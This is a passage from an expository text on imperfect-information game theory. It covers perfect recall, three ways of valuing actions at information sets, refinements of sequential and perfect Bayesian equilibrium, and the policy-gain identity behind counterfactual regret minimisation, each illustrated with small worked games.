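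Perfect recall can also fail when nobody forgets anything. Carminati and colleagues treat a team, such as a pair of bridge partners, as a single player. Each partner has to act without seeing the other's cards, so the combined player loses access to one partner's hand whenever the other acts. Information sets that reflect this loss are correct if they are meant to describe the information available for each decision.

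Schlegel and Sun have the opposite worry from Halpern and Pass. They think perfect recall suits people, who can't forget on purpose, but may be needlessly restrictive for artificial agents. An agent running on secure hardware could inspect information on a possible buyer's behalf and provably delete it if the buyer decided not to pay, so the rules of the game could stop a player from remembering.

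### Where the consequences matter

The arguments about beliefs, deviations and regret rely on different consequences of perfect recall. For regret, Sakos states that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets.

| Later argument | What it takes from perfect recall |
|---|---|
| Own reach cancels out of the beliefs at an information set | Own reach is the same at every history in the set |
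| A deviation gain breaks down into contributions from single information sets | Own reach factors out of each set, and no path meets a set twice |
| Regrets at different information sets add up without double counting | The sets form a forest, and those that follow different actions are disjoint |

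## Weighting the histories inside an information set

Calling a bet in the small game wins or loses two units, depending on the hand, so the value of calling depends on how much weight each hand gets. Researchers use three weightings, all computed from reach probabilities, and each gives the same action a different value.

### Belief, others' reach and full reach

Let h be a history in player i's information set I, and let Q_i(h, a) be i's expected payoff when i takes action a at h and everyone follows their policies afterwards. Player i does not know which history has occurred, so the value of a at the whole set has to combine these payoffs:

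- The conditional value, or Q-value, weights each history by belief, which is the probability of h given that play has reached I.
- The counterfactual value weights each history by others' reach, r_-i(h).
- The trajectory value weights each history by its full reach, r(h).

Over the histories in an information set I, beliefs sum to 1, the others' reach probabilities sum to r_-i(I), and the full reach probabilities sum to r(I), the probability that play reaches I. The others' reach is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out player i's own reach, so it gives the weights that would apply if player i had played to reach I.

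*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) defines all three values and calls the one weighted by full reach the "trajectory Q-value". Economists use the same quantity without naming it. For example, *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) sums payoffs weighted by full reach and then divides by r(I) to get the conditional payoff.

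Suppose again that Player 1 enters with probability 0.1 and Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three. At the information set facing a bet, the values are:

| Value | Weight on each hand | Fold | Call | Call minus fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Trajectory | 0.025 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

When Player 2 bets, calling earns Player 1 an average of one unit more than folding. If Player 1 always entered, they would face a bet in half of all games, so calling would add 0.5 units per game. If Player 1 enters one time in ten, they face a bet in one game out of twenty, so calling adds 0.05 units per game.

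### How own reach cancels

The three values differ only by constant factors at any one information set. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, derive the factor between conditional and counterfactual values from Bayes' rule. The belief in h is its share of the set's total reach:

belief(h) = r(h) / Σ r(h′), summed over all histories h′ in I.

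The sum is the probability of reaching I, since no path meets I twice. Splitting each reach into its two factors gives

belief(h) = r_i(h) · r_-i(h) / Σ r_i(h′) · r_-i(h′).

With perfect recall, own reach is r_i(I) throughout the set, so it cancels:

belief(h) = r_-i(h) / r_-i(I).

Player i's beliefs at I thus depend on what chance and the other players do, and not on i's own policy. Multiplying both sides by Q_i(h, a) and summing over the set gives the conversion between the values:

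- conditional value = counterfactual value / r_-i(I)
- trajectory value = counterfactual value × r_i(I) = conditional value × r(I)

In the example, r_-i(I) is 1/2 and r_i(I) is 0.1. Folding has a counterfactual value of −1/2, so its conditional value is −1/2 ÷ 1/2 = −1 and its trajectory value is −1/2 × 0.1 = −0.05.

Conditional and counterfactual values differ by the factor r_-i(I). Earlier researchers had suggested that the two are about equal when a player rarely meets the same information set twice in one game, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that they differ even under perfect recall, which rules out such repeats. The values are equal when one player acts alone and nothing is random, because r_-i(I) is then always 1. They differ greatly at information sets that chance or the opponents make unlikely.

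### Same ranking, different sizes

As long as the factors are positive, all three values rank the actions at a single information set in the same order. They differ in how much one information set counts relative to another.

Suppose Player 1 plans to call every bet and the opponent bluffs with one weak hand in three. Entering then earns 1/2 more than staying out. Player 1 makes that choice at the start of the game, where every reach probability is 1, so the gain is 1/2 under all three values. The gain from calling a bet instead of folding is 1 in conditional value, 1/2 in counterfactual value and 0.05 in trajectory value. The response to a bet therefore looks twice as important, equally important or a tenth as important as the decision to enter, respectively.

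The values also behave differently when policies change from one game to the next. For a bluffing rate b and an entry probability e, calling instead of folding gains

- (9b − 1)/(1 + 3b) in conditional value
- (9b − 1)/4 in counterfactual value
- e(9b − 1)/4 in trajectory value.

Only the conditional gain has b in its denominator, because a higher bluffing rate also makes bets more common. This affects averages. Suppose Player 2 never bluffs in one game and bluffs with 30% of weak hands in the next:

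| Gain from calling | b = 0 | b = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −1 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Counterfactual | −0.25 | 0.425 | 0.0875 |

A Player 1 who plays both games will earn more by calling in both than by folding in both, even though the average conditional gain favours folding. The conditional average weights the games equally, but Player 1 faces a bet with probability 0.25 in the first and 0.475 in the second. Counterfactual values already include these probabilities, and the average counterfactual value is exactly the gain from calling against the average bluffing rate of 0.15.

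Trajectory values also depend on Player 1's own behaviour. If Player 1 always enters the first game but enters the second with probability 0.1, the trajectory gains from calling are −0.25 and 0.0425, so folding looks better overall. That is correct for a player with those entry probabilities, but a poor guide for one still deciding how often to enter. Learning algorithms adjust policies over many games, so their behaviour depends on which value they use.

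### When a player avoids an information set

If Player 1 never enters, play never reaches the bet. All trajectory values there are zero, so applying Bayes' rule to full reach gives 0/0. But the others' reach is still 1/4 for each hand, so the formula that omits own reach gives a belief of 1/2 in each. Any positive entry probability would give the same beliefs.

It would be a mistake to let Player 1 believe anything at all there. Suppose Player 2 bluffs with every weak hand, while Player 1 stays out and would fold to a bet, convinced that every bet means a strong hand. Nobody can then do better by changing a single decision:

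- Player 1 would lose a unit by entering and then folding.
- Given the belief in a strong hand, folding loses one unit and calling loses two.
- Player 2 does well to bluff against someone who folds.

But Player 1 could gain one unit by entering and calling. The belief is wrong because weighting the histories by others' reach gives a strong hand a probability of only 1/4. With that belief, calling earns 1 and folding earns −1.

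The one-shot deviation principle offers a convenient test for equilibrium by checking one decision at a time. The test works only if a player's beliefs at different information sets are consistent with each other. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, notes that a definition based on this test needs an extra condition on beliefs, "pre-consistency", which requires consistency among the information sets of the same player.

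### When the others make an information set impossible

When the other players' reach probability is zero, counterfactual and trajectory values are zero for every action, so they give no basis for choosing among actions, as with the $10,000 blunder. Conditional values can still provide one, but the beliefs they use must come from somewhere other than Bayes' rule.

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives a small game that shows what is at stake. Player 1 chooses Stop, Top or Bottom. Stop ends the game with a payoff of 2 to each player. Otherwise Player 2 chooses Left or Right, knowing that Player 1 did not stop but not whether the choice was Top or Bottom. Van Damme leaves one payoff open, and setting it to 3 gives this table, with Player 1's payoff first:

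| Player 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium. So do Stop and Right, because Player 1 would get at most 1 by continuing against Right, and Player 2 never has to move. Whether Right is a sensible plan depends on what Player 2 would believe if Player 1 unexpectedly continued. Let q be the probability Player 2 would then assign to Bottom. Left always gives Player 2 a payoff of 1, and Right gives 3q on average, so Right is best if q is at least 1/3. If Player 2 considers Top and Bottom equally likely, Player 2 will play Right, which gives Player 1 a reason to stop. If Player 2 is sure of Top, Left is better, and Player 1 should play Top and get 3.

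Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the solution. An assessment consists of a policy for every player and a belief for every information set, including sets that play never reaches. It is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the player's policy for the rest of the game is optimal given those beliefs and the other players' policies.

The most permissive concept of this kind is weak sequential equilibrium. It requires sequential rationality and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule at information sets reached with positive probability, but it allows any beliefs elsewhere. Both equilibria of van Damme's game satisfy these requirements.

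Bonanno considers the concept too weak. In a variant of the game that illustrates the problem, Player 1 first chooses between Stop and Continue, and chooses between Top and Bottom only after continuing. As before, Player 2 learns that Player 1 has continued but not which action followed. If Player 1 stops but would play Top after continuing, and Player 2 would believe that Player 1 had played Bottom and would play Right, the result is a weak sequential equilibrium, because no rule restricts Player 2's belief. But in the part of the game after Continue, Player 2 is playing Right against Top and would do better with Left. The policies therefore fail Selten's older requirement of subgame perfection, under which policies must form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that starts from a single history and contains only complete information sets.

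Authors name these equilibrium concepts differently. Konicki and colleagues describe a weak sequential equilibrium that also places no restrictions on choices off the equilibrium path. Van Damme uses "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for what Bonanno calls weak sequential equilibrium, while Bonanno uses "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for a stronger concept.

### Beliefs as limits

Kreps and Wilson's own requirement, which they call consistency, uses policies that give every action a positive probability. Play can reach every information set under these fully mixed policies, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. An assessment is consistent if some sequence of fully mixed policies approaches its policies while the resulting beliefs approach its beliefs. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational.

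In the version where Player 1 has a single decision, suppose Player 1 intends to play Stop but plays Top with probability (1 − q)ε and Bottom with probability qε. Player 2's belief in Bottom is then q for every ε > 0. This q can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, and the beliefs 0 and 1 arise when the probability of one mistake vanishes faster than that of the other. Consistency therefore rules out no belief here, and Stop with Right is a sequential equilibrium.

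With the decision split in two, suppose Player 1 continues with probability ε and then plays Bottom with probability δ. The reach probabilities are ε(1 − δ) for Top and εδ for Bottom. The ε cancels, much as the player's own reach probability did, so Player 2 believes Bottom was played with probability δ. Since Player 1 intends to play Top after continuing, δ must shrink to zero. Player 2 must then believe Top was played and respond with Left, so only the equilibrium with Top and Left survives.

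Van Damme remarks that the difference between the two versions appears inessential. Player 1 has the same options in both, and Player 2 learns the same thing. So the beliefs in Kreps and Wilson's theory depend on how one draws the tree, which is awkward for a theory of rational play.

Kreps and Wilson conceded that their definition of consistency was "not completely intuitive on its own", and Cao and Dang quote later complaints, including Osborne and Rubinstein's description of it as a rather opaque technical assumption. Kreps and Wilson had tried to justify it with a more intuitive idea called structural consistency, in which a surprised player adopts a new hypothesis about the policies in use and derives beliefs from it. They claimed that consistent beliefs can always be explained this way, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed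 that this is false. Van Damme doubts the idea itself, because a player who now thinks the others are following different policies should respond to those, whereas sequential rationality requires a best response to the original ones.

The definition is also hard to apply because it gives no method for finding a suitable sequence of policies. Cao and Dang describe approximate equilibria with polynomial equations and inequalities, then take limits in two stages to reach a sequential equilibrium. This lets them find all the sequential equilibria of small games by hand. For other games, they give a numerical method that follows a smooth path to one sequential equilibrium.

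### Ranking histories by plausibility

Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium replaces limits with a ranking of all histories from most to least plausible. The ranking has to satisfy three conditions:

- Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible.
- At every information set, at least one action preserves plausibility, and an action that does so at one history in the set does so at all of them.
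- Chance moves always preserve plausibility.

An assessment fits the ranking if its strategies give positive probability to exactly the actions that preserve plausibility, and its beliefs give positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in each information set. Bonanno calls this AGM-consistency, after the belief revision theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium must also be sequentially rational and apply Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories.

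In the split version of van Damme's game, Top preserves plausibility after Continue and Bottom does not, so Player 2 must believe in Top. In the original version, the ranking can put either action first or make them equal. The ranking can also rule out beliefs that subgame perfection allows. In one of Bonanno's examples, Player 1 opens with a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, Player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 moves after a, after b and d, or after b and e, without knowing which. Suppose Player 1 plans to play c, Player 2 plans to play d, and Player 3 plans an action that is best only after b and e. These policies are subgame perfect because the game has no proper subgames. But Player 3 would have to think it possible that Player 2 played e, which is less plausible than d, so no ranking supports these policies.

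Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is subgame perfect. Since every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, it also has a perfect Bayesian one. The converses fail. Bonanno shows the gap between sequential and perfect Bayesian equilibrium with a game in which Player 1 could make four unexpected opening moves, b, c, d and e. Player 2 cannot tell b from c, and intends to answer either with g rather than h. Player 2 also cannot tell d from e, and intends to answer either with r rather than s. Player 3 then holds these beliefs:

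| Histories Player 3 cannot tell apart | Belief |
|---|---|
| b, g and d, r | 1/2 each |
| b, h and d, s | 1/2 each |
| c, g and e, r | 1/2 each |
| c, h and e, s | certain of e, s |

A plausibility ranking can produce this table, but no sequence of fully mixed policies can. In such a sequence, the probabilities of g and r approach 1, so the first row requires b and d to become equally likely, and the third row requires the same for c and e. The second row then requires h and s to become equally likely. Reach probabilities are products, so "c, h" and "e, s" must also become equally likely, and the last belief would have to be 1/2 each. Bonanno's definition allows Player 3 to think that Player 2's mistakes are connected with Player 1's, but Kreps and Wilson's does not, because Player 2 has to use the same probability for h after b as after c.

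Some authors also require that a player who has ruled out an opponent's hidden type keep its probability at zero. Van Damme finds this rule unconvincing and warns that some games have no Nash equilibrium that satisfies it.

### Equilibria with small mistakes

Selten's 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, instead considers games in which players make mistakes, or "tremble", with small probabilities, so play can reach every part of the tree. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has one.

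Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, but a perfect equilibrium must be optimal while mistakes are still possible, whereas a sequential equilibrium has to be optimal only in the limit. The difference appears if Player 2's payoff of 3 in van Damme's game is changed to 1. If Player 2 is certain of Bottom, she now gets 1 from either Left or Right, so Stop with Right is still a sequential equilibrium. But if there is any chance of Top, Left is strictly better, so the equilibrium is not perfect. Such cases depend on exact ties, and for almost all payoffs the perfect and sequential equilibria are the same.

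With the payoff back at 3, Stop and Right form a perfect equilibrium, because the definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes supports them, such as one in which Bottom is as likely as Top. Bottom is worse for Player 1 than Top whatever Player 2 does, and without it only Top and Left would be perfect. Adding an action that Player 1 should never choose therefore creates a new perfect equilibrium. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, removes this oddity by making worse mistakes much rarer, so Player 2 must believe that Player 1 chose Top. Van Damme adds that two-player zero-sum games have essentially one proper equilibrium, which cautiously exploits the opponent's mistakes.

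Treating every surprise as a mistake can be unreasonable. In another of van Damme's examples, Player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or enter a game in which both players choose at the same time. Player 1 gets 3 in one equilibrium of that game and 1 in the other. In one proper equilibrium of the whole game, Player 1 takes the 2 because Player 2 would expect the equilibrium that gives Player 1 only 1. But a Player 1 who gives up a certain 2 can hardly be aiming for 1. Player 2 ought to infer that Player 1 is aiming for 3 and play accordingly, which would make entering worthwhile. This reasoning is called forward induction, and none of the equilibrium concepts described so far captures it.

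Researchers compute equilibria with mistakes using the minimum action probabilities described earlier. The probabilities of these mistakes multiply, so with a minimum of 0.01, a history that requires three of them can have a reach as low as one in a million. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy in the original game and speed in finding good play off the equilibrium path. The paper's algorithm for two-player zero-sum games adjusts the minimum as it runs, and it outperformed existing methods on both measures in the paper's experiments.

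### Computing perfect Bayesian equilibria

Konicki and colleagues developed an algorithm, PBE-CFR, that finds perfect Bayesian equilibria of two-player games. It modifies counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method that improves action probabilities over many rounds by comparing counterfactual values. PBE-CFR instead compares conditional values, which omit the factor r_-i(I), so it can also improve play at information sets that the others' policies make impossible to reach.

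After each round, the algorithm updates the beliefs. It applies Bayes' rule at information sets that play can reach. At the others, it ranks the histories by plausibility and divides the belief equally among the most plausible ones. This equal division is a convention, and it can affect which equilibrium the algorithm accepts. If Top and Bottom are equally plausible in van Damme's game, Player 2's belief in Bottom is 1/2, so the expected payoff is 3/2 from Right and 1 from Left. If the payoff of 3 were 1.5 instead, the expected payoff from Right would be only 3/4, and Left would be better for Player 2 under the same belief.

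For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues give a proof that the averaged policies and their beliefs converge to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. One step bounds a player's regret at an information set under the averaged policies by the average of the regrets from the individual rounds. For conditional values, this bound fails for some sequences of policies. In the earlier example with bluffing rates of 0 and 0.3, a Player 1 who folds both times has no average conditional regret, but would gain 0.24 by calling against the average rate of 0.15. The guarantee must therefore depend on some specific property of the policies that the algorithm produces.

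Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games not covered by the zero-sum guarantee. The games were derived from a variant of the bidding card game Goofspiel and had payoffs on the order of 10. In each game, they recorded the largest gain available from changing the action at any one information set. This gain averaged 0.0104 after 500 rounds and 0.0073 after 5,000 for the smaller variant, and 0.0113 and 0.0096 for the larger one. These are good approximations, but ten times as many rounds improved them by only 30% and 15%. Running times were usually longer than for ordinary CFR but of the same order of magnitude.

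They also tested whether the refinement helps build a simplified model of a game too large to write down. Their procedure repeatedly solves the current model, computes best responses to the solution in a simulator of the full game, and adds them to the model. In a Goofspiel variant that hides Player 1's current action from Player 2, using perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly gave better models than using the Nash equilibria from ordinary CFR. In a bargaining game, neither was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that this is because most information sets in the bargaining models contained a single history, so only one belief was possible at each of them.

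## What a change of policy gains

A player who switches policy may change action probabilities at many information sets, and a change at one affects how often play reaches later ones. The total gain is still an exact sum of terms, one for each of the player's information sets, with values computed under the old policy and weights computed under the new one.

### The identity

Suppose player i switches from policy σ to policy σ′ and everyone else's policy stays the same. At an information set I, let v_I(a) be the counterfactual value of action a when i follows σ afterwards, and let v_I be the average of these values under σ's action probabilities. The counterfactual advantage of a is the difference:

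A_I(a) = v_I(a) − v_I.

Averaging these advantages under the new action probabilities gives A_I(σ′). The gain from the switch is then

u_i(σ′) − u_i(σ) = Σ r_i′(I) · A_I(σ′), summed over all of i's information sets,

where r_i′(I) is i's own reach of I under σ′. An information set where σ and σ′ agree adds nothing to the sum, because the old probabilities have an average advantage of zero.

The identity holds for any number of players and any payoffs, provided i has perfect recall. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) states it in terms of realization weights and describes it as the standard link between local and global gains in counterfactual regret minimisation. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) gives a version summed over many rounds of play.

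### Proof

For any history h, let V(h) be i's expected payoff from h onwards if everyone, including i, follows the old policies. At the start of the game, V is u_i(σ). At a terminal history z, it is the payoff u_i(z). Let h₀, h₁, …, h_m be the histories on the path from the start to z, so that h_m = z. Then

u_i(z) − u_i(σ) = [V(h₁) − V(h₀)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + … + [V(h_m) − V(h_{m−1})],

because every value between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Sums that cancel like this are said to telescope.

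Now let i play σ′, and average both sides over all the ways the game can go. The left side becomes u_i(σ′) − u_i(σ). On the right, a move by chance or another player changes V by zero on average, since their probabilities are the ones that V already assumes. Only i's own moves contribute. If i moves at h, the average change is Σ σ′(a) · [Q_i(h, a) − V(h)], where the sum runs over the available actions and Q_i(h, a) is the expected payoff after a under the old policies. Weighting each such history by its reach r′(h) under the new policy gives

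u_i(σ′) − u_i(σ) = Σ r′(h) · Σ σ′(a) · [Q_i(h, a) − V(h)], summed over the histories h where i moves.

The next step is the first to require perfect recall. It groups the histories by information set and splits r′(h) into r_i′(h) · r_-i(h). With perfect recall, r_i′(h) is the same for every history in I, so it can move outside the sum over those histories. The remaining sum weights each history's payoff change by the others' reach, and it equals A_I(σ′). Without perfect recall, r_i′(h) would have to stay inside the sum, and the term for I would depend on how σ′ plays at earlier information sets.

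*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) reaches a similar result by changing the policy in stages. The player uses the new policy for the first k decisions and the old one afterwards. Raising k by one changes the payoff by the terms for one layer of information sets, and adding these changes over all layers gives the total change in payoff.

### Two changes that only work together

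In the small game, suppose again that Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three, while Player 1 stays out and would fold to a bet. Entering then has a counterfactual advantage of 0 and calling has one of 1/2. The identity accounts for the earlier finding that Player 1 gains only by changing both decisions:

| Change | New own reach of the bet | Term for entering | Term for answering the bet | Gain |
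|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, but still fold | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, but plan to call | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1/2 | 0 |
| Enter and call | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1/2 | 1/2 |

The identity assigns the whole gain of 1/2 to the bet, although calling achieves nothing unless Player 1 also enters. This assignment depends partly on which formula we use. Applying the identity to the switch back from σ′ to σ and reversing the signs gives another exact formula for the same gain. It weights each set by own reach under the old policy and values each action as if the player followed the new policy afterwards. Player 1's old own reach of the bet is 0, so the bet contributes nothing. Entering contributes the whole 1/2, because it is worth that much to a player who will call. The gain requires both changes, so neither formula shows which decision was the mistake. The original identity is more useful for finding improvements,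 because we can calculate all the advantages before choosing a new policy.

Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, discuss an even simpler case, the game In or Out, which comes from von Stengel and Forges. A single player chooses In or Out and, after choosing In, chooses again. Choosing In twice pays 1 and anything else pays 0. A player who plans Out both times gains nothing by changing either choice alone.

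Sometimes one of the terms is negative. In the earlier case where Player 2 bluffs with every weak hand, entering has an advantage of −1 and calling has an advantage of 2, which together give the gain of 1.

A gain can also require changes on different branches. In an example by Revan MacQueen, which Morrill and colleagues describe, Player 1 can stop and receive 1, or continue. Player 2 then chooses left or right, and Player 1 sees the choice and picks an action that pays 2 or one that pays −2. Suppose Player 2 chooses each side half the time, and Player 1 stops but would pick the bad action on both sides. Continuing has an advantage of −2 − 1 = −3. On each side, others' reach is 1/2 and the good action pays 4 more than the bad one, so its advantage is 1/2 × 4 = 2. Continuing and switching to the good action on only one side changes Player 1's expected payoff by −3 + 2 = −1, while switching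 on both sides changes it by −3 + 2 + 2 = 1.

### Why the new policy's reach is the right weight

In these examples Player 1 never reached the bet under the old policy, so weighting by the old own reach would miss the whole gain. The old weights also give the wrong amount when the old policy does reach the bet. Suppose Player 2 again bluffs with one weak hand in three, and Player 1 currently enters one time in ten and always folds. Switching to always entering and calling gains 1/2. Weighting calling's advantage of 1/2 by the old own reach of 0.1 gives only 0.05. This is the trajectory gain found earlier, and it is correct only if Player 1 keeps entering one time in ten.

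Reinforcement learning has a closely related result, the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for a single agent that moves between states and collects rewards, with later rewards discounted. The version closest to a game tree has a fixed number of steps, and Sun (2021) leaves it as an exercise in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. In this version, a new policy's gain over an old one is the sum, over all steps, of the expected advantage of the new policy's actions. Each advantage is calculated as if the agent followed the old policy afterwards, but the expectation is over the states that the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford's proof also uses a telescoping sum, adding and subtracting the old policy's value at every step.

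The lemma applies to a game when we hold the other players' policies fixed and treat player i's information sets as the states. We can do this because, with perfect recall, i's own policy does not affect the beliefs at those sets. Under the new policy, i visits I with probability r_i′(I) · r_-i(I). The lemma multiplies this probability by the advantage in conditional value, which is the counterfactual advantage divided by r_-i(I), so r_-i(I) cancels and leaves the identity for games.

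Kakade and Langford describe a "measure mismatch". If an agent moves slightly towards a new policy, the change in payoff is approximately the new policy's advantage weighted by how often the old policy visits each state. But the full gain from switching depends on how often the new policy visits each state. An agent can therefore be far from optimal even though no small change seems to help.

The difference can be large, as the small game shows. If player 1 starts from staying out and folding, against an opponent who bluffs with one weak hand in three, and moves a fraction α of the way towards entering and calling at both decisions, player 1's payoff becomes α²/2. At α = 0.1 this is 0.005, a hundredth of the full gain. At α = 0 the slope is zero, so a method that follows the gradient of the payoff would not leave that point. Morrill and colleagues accordingly associate standard policy gradient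 methods with deviations that change a single decision and then return to the original policy.

Long chains of decisions make this worse. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent has to move right along a row of 50 states to reach a goal, but two of its three actions move it left. If it picks actions at random, it needs about 10^15 steps on average to get there. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient from its experience is zero.

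### Checking one action at a time

Player i's own reach is never negative, so if no action at any of i's information sets has a positive counterfactual advantage, every term in the identity is zero or negative for every possible new policy. Player i's present policy is then a best response. This is a form of the one-shot (or one-step) deviation principle. If every player's policy meets this condition, the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

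The one-step test needs far fewer comparisons than a direct check of every complete plan. In Kuhn's three-card poker, Player 1 has six information sets with two actions each, so a direct check would compare the current policy with 2^6 = 64 complete plans. The one-step test makes six comparisons, each between the two actions at one information set.

Testing the counterfactual advantages is important because testing the change in total payoff instead would miss gains that require two changes at once.

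By the same reasoning, a player can find a best response by working backwards from their last decisions. Each counterfactual value depends on the player's own later choices but not on earlier ones, so once the later choices are settled, the player can pick the best action at the preceding information set. With b = 1/3, Player 1 first switches from folding to calling. This leaves the payoff at 0, but entering is now worth 1/2, so Player 1 then switches to entering. This backward order always exists under perfect recall, because the player's information sets form a forest.

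The version of the principle that uses beliefs also needs those beliefs to be consistent. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives a game in which a player moves twice and no change at a single information set looks profitable under the beliefs held there. Changing the later action lowers the player's expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the later beliefs but raises it from 1 to 2 under the earlier ones. The player would therefore want to commit to the change at the first decision but would regret it at the second. The paper rules this out by requiring consistency in Kreps and Wilson's sense. Counterfactual values avoid the problem because the weights at all of a player's sets come from the same policies of chance and the other players.

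### Mistakes in equilibrium

A policy can fail the one-step test and still be a best response. If player i changes the policy only at information set I, i's own reach of I stays the same, and switching to action a there gains r_i(I) · A_I(a). A best response can therefore have a positive advantage only at sets where i's own reach is zero, since the gain there is zero however large the advantage is.

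Change the small game so that staying out pays Player 1 1/2 instead of 0. Suppose Player 1 stays out and would fold to a bet, while Player 2 would bluff with one weak hand in four. This is a Nash equilibrium:

- Player 1 gets 1/2. Entering would pay 1/8 with folding and 7/16 with calling, both of which are less.
- Player 2 never gets to act, so no change of policy affects the result.

But folding would be a mistake, because calling has a counterfactual advantage of 5/16. Correcting only this mistake would not raise Player 1's payoff, since play never reaches the bet. Player 1 would also have to enter, which has an advantage of 1/8 − 1/2 = −3/8. Entering and calling would therefore change Player 1's payoff by −3/8 + 5/16 = −1/16.

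Player 2's policy also contains a mistake, but the one-step test doesn't detect it. Against a Player 1 who folds to every bet, Player 2 should always bluff, because with a weak hand bluffing wins one unit and checking loses one. But Player 1 never enters, so others' reach and every counterfactual advantage are zero at Player 2's information set. In this respect, Player 2's policy resembles empty threats in perfect-information games. Graf and colleagues give an example in which Player 2 plans an action that yields 0 instead of 1, at a point that Player 1 never allows the game to reach.

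There are thus three standards of increasing strictness:

| Standard | Where the player's policy must be optimal |
|---|---|
| Best response | Sets that the whole profile reaches |
| No positive counterfactual advantage | Sets that chance and the other players leave open |
| Sequential rationality | Every set, given some belief there |

In the modified game, both policies are best responses, but Player 1's fails the middle standard and Player 2's fails only the strictest one.

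A player who meets the middle standard has no better way to continue from any information set that the others do not rule out. This follows from applying the identity to the part of the game below that set. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) calls a policy that maximises counterfactual value at every information set a counterfactual best response. Morrill and colleagues define a similar standard for repeated play, "observable sequential rationality", which sets no requirement at information sets that the others rule out. They argue that this omission does no harm when judging past play, since nobody experienced those situations. The omission matters more if the policy will later face different opponents.

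Unreached sets cause a related difficulty when the new policy in the identity is an equilibrium policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, suppose each player considers switching to an equilibrium policy while the other keeps the present one. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* shows that the sum of the two players' gains is never negative. This sum consists of counterfactual advantages weighted by own reach in equilibrium, so the weights stay fixed as the players' present policies change. But a set that the player's equilibrium policy avoids has zero weight, so the inequality gives no information about play there. The paper's convergence results therefore assume an equilibrium in which each player's own reach is positive at all of that player's sets. The original small game has such an equilibrium, since Player 1 always enters. The modified game does not, because Player 2 can hold Player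 1 to 1/3 after entry, so Player 1 stays out in every equilibrium.

The players can remove the mistakes from the modified game without changing its value by using the equilibrium of the original game after entry. Player 1 still stays out, but would call with probability 2/3, and Player 2 would bluff with probability 1/9. Graf and colleagues automate such calculations with a program that uses the one-step principle to write sequential rationality as a finite system of equations and inequalities. For each action at each information set, an inequality requires that the action earn no more than the present policy, and an equation requires that it earn exactly as much if the player ever uses it. These conditions are linear in the beliefs and polynomial in the action probabilities. Together with a polynomial version of consistency, they describe all the sequential equilibria of a finite game, and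 the program can solve them with some payoffs or chance probabilities left as unknowns.

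## Regret over repeated play

A single change of policy brings a gain against opponents who keep their own policies. When people play a game many times, the opponents' policies change from round to round, and one fixed alternative has to do well against all of them together. A player's regret is the total payoff that the best single policy would have earned against the policies the others actually used, minus the total payoff the player did earn. After T rounds it is

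R_i = max over fixed policies σ* of Σ [u_i(σ*, σ_-i^t) − u_i(σ^t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Here σ^t is the profile in round t, and σ_-i^t is the other players' part of it. Dividing by T gives the average regret.

Suppose that over two rounds of the small game, Player 2 never bluffs in the first and bluffs with 30% of weak hands in the second, while Player 1 enters and folds to every bet in both. Player 1 earns 0.5 and then 0.05, or 0.55 in total. Entering and calling in both rounds would have earned 0.25 and 0.475, or 0.725 in total, which is the most any fixed policy could earn, so Player 1's regret is 0.175. If Player 1 had folded in the first round and called in the second, the total would have been 0.975 and the regret −0.25. Regret can be negative because it compares a player who may change policy between rounds with the best fixed policy.

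### From low regret to equilibrium

If both players of a two-player zero-sum game have low average regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. The proof relies on the payoff being linear in each player's realization weights. Because of this, a fixed policy σ* earns the same against Player 2's average weights as it earned on average against Player 2's separate policies. Player 1's average regret is therefore

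(best-response payoff against Player 2's average policy) − (Player 1's average payoff so far).

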